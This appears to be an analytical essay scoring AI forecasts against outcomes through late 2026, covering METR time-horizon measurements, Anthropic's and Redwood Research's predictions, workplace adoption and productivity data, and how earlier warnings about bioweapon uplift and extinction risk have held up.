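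|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Competitive programming score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
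| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. Less than two years later, according to Todd, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI, was one of the few people who predicted it, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

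Todd says he went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

He is not a neutral judge, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. But he scored his own forecasts as harshly as anyone else's, and most of the numbers are easy to check. The period he chose is a bigger problem. Someone who always expects rapid progress will seem like a good forecaster after eighteen fast months, but would not have seemed like one after the 1960s.

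### How METR measures progress

Test scores are poorly suited to long-range forecasts because they stop at 100%. METR uses a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. A simplified version of the curve is

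chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h),

where t is the human time for the task and h is the horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how hard the task is, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. According to METR (2026), horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. November 2026 was 20 months later, so that trend would have given

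1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The two ends of this comparison come from different sets of tasks. METR enlarged its set in January 2026, which left the long-run doubling time unchanged. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones. So 27 hours is clearly more than 7, but the comparison doesn't establish a precise 27-fold gain.

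Two outsiders have checked the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while growing from 30 minutes to 5 hours took far more. This makes the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, an estimated horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

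METR's own staff have struggled to predict the time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to her first forecast, though METR measured it on tasks that did not exist when she made either one.

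### Company leaders' predictions

Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. If their January 2025 forecasts of AGI in two to five years are off by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040. That is a guess, since errors over months may not grow in proportion over years.

Some individual predictions have been right and others wrong. Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that 2026 would probably bring systems that could reach novel insights, and AI did reach them in mathematics that year. Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but it wasn't, on any ordinary meaning of "smarter".

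Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps "essentially all" of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an autumn 2025 analysis by a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, judged that AI had not reached 90% on time. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers kept, but they said it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

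Those two facts are compatible. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the working week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 73, so output rises by

100 ÷ 73 − 1 ≈ 37%.

Amodei's figure of "90% of code" could have been exactly right and still have misled an investor who took it to mean a tenfold increase in software.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic made its boldest prediction in March 2025, and it is nearly due. In a public post about its AI policy recommendations to the White House, the company wrote "we expect" powerful AI to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research noticed that this claim was stronger than the one in the document Anthropic submitted, which said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's "Machines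 of Loving Grace", which the post credits with the prediction, said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Changing "could" to "expect" without new evidence is a small case of hype.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6%. To make the prediction testable sooner, Redwood worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right.

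| Date | Speed of Anthropic's research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times normal | A day of human work |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | |

Redwood Research expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the table's first row. The result lies between the two forecasts, and how close it is to each depends on the measure.

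Measured by task length, AI progress is well behind Anthropic's prediction. Redwood Research suggested halving METR's horizon to allow for the messier work inside an AI company, which reduces it from 27 hours to 13.5, a little under two working days. That exceeds Redwood's own forecast but is far short of Anthropic's "many months".

Whether AI has sped up engineers as much as forecast depends on the source. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made them four times as productive, which is ahead of the forecast in the table, but an earlier METR experiment found a factor of at most 1.2.

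The overall pace of research favours Anthropic most. Redwood Research had guessed that overall progress would speed up by about 70% only once AI made engineers ten times as fast, which is further along than the September row. Lifland and colleagues already infer a speedup of that size from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check a striking claim about a company that sold shares two weeks later.

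Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI will probably still prove too early. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, but most of their methods give a date of July or later, and powerful AI would also have to match Nobel Prize winners in other fields. Even so, the 6% estimate now looks too low. Redwood Research had also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level ten months early.

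The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, has also been more accurate than most critics expected. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues think AI's speedup of research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

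An uneventful 2027 would not by itself prove the AI 2027 forecast wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years for AGI, which is a weaker claim than a 50% chance by then. For example, if AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in every later year, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

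### What AI does in ordinary work

METR warns against reading a horizon as the amount of a job that AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained and mostly easy to check. The people it times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need far less time. In the November tests, METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of them useful.

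Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a newer Claude model had reached 82% by mid-November while OpenAI's newest was still at 65%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

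The newest Claude and OpenAI models scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard tests but 17 points apart on this work, so an investor who relied on the index would have missed the difference.

AI has also improved at freelance work, though it still fails at most projects. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, measures how often AI does a paid project at least as well as the professional who originally did it. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model succeeded on 15.8% of them, up from 2.5% when the test began.

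The harshest comparison is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). It used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap was growing. Where the extrapolation gave ten hours, the figure for OpenAI's researchers was about 18 minutes. This is a fair criticism of using METR's chart to predict when companies will replace their researchers, though a little unfair to METR, because part of the error comes from the extrapolation and METR itself says that models do worse on messy tasks.

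AI use is spreading slowly outside the AI industry. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit.

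National productivity figures show even less effect from AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

A rough calculation shows why this is unsurprising. If AI helps with 5.7% of work and cuts the time for that work by a quarter (an invented but generous figure), it saves about 1.4% of all working time. Over the three years between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary swings in productivity would easily hide. The AI companies' huge sales don't contradict this, because revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world's output.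 Revenue can therefore beat every forecast and still have little effect on the economy as a whole.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the effect

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this lag to last. They call AI transformative and think it will keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. AI might discover drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In the 2026 essay, the three researchers also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

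On this view, many AI executives are wrong about society rather than about AI. Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years may be right about what the models will be able to discover but far too early about when anyone will benefit. Kapoor and colleagues add that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine will overcome every obstacle.

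The argument is weaker when an AI company is its own customer. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval to let Claude do its research, and it has strong reasons to reorganise quickly. If AI is already speeding up its work by 1.7 times, as Lifland and colleagues believe, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't slow that work, though it could still delay the profits shareholders expect.

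Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. People who accused the industry of hype in 2025 were mostly wrong about what AI would be able to do, but they have so far been closer to right about how much it would change work outside the industry.

### When a warning comes true

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, gives people with only basic training meaningful help towards making biological weapons. Amodei was about right about the ability he described, although no such attack has followed and AI companies do much of the testing themselves.

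The warning of extinction is much harder to score. Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. If humanity survives to 2036, that will be weak evidence against his forecast, because someone who said 10% would expect survival nine times out of ten. People can only score the steps that are supposed to come first, such as AI that does long tasks unaided and speeds up its own development. Those have mostly come sooner than outsiders expected, but a person can accept all of them and still think extinction is very unlikely.

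An accurate warning can still work as advertising. Investors who bought into Anthropic in September 2025, when it was worth $183 billion, saw its value rise about eightfold by the time it sold shares to the public. If talk of dangerous, powerful AI helped persuade them, it was a sales pitch, but it didn't exaggerate AI's power.
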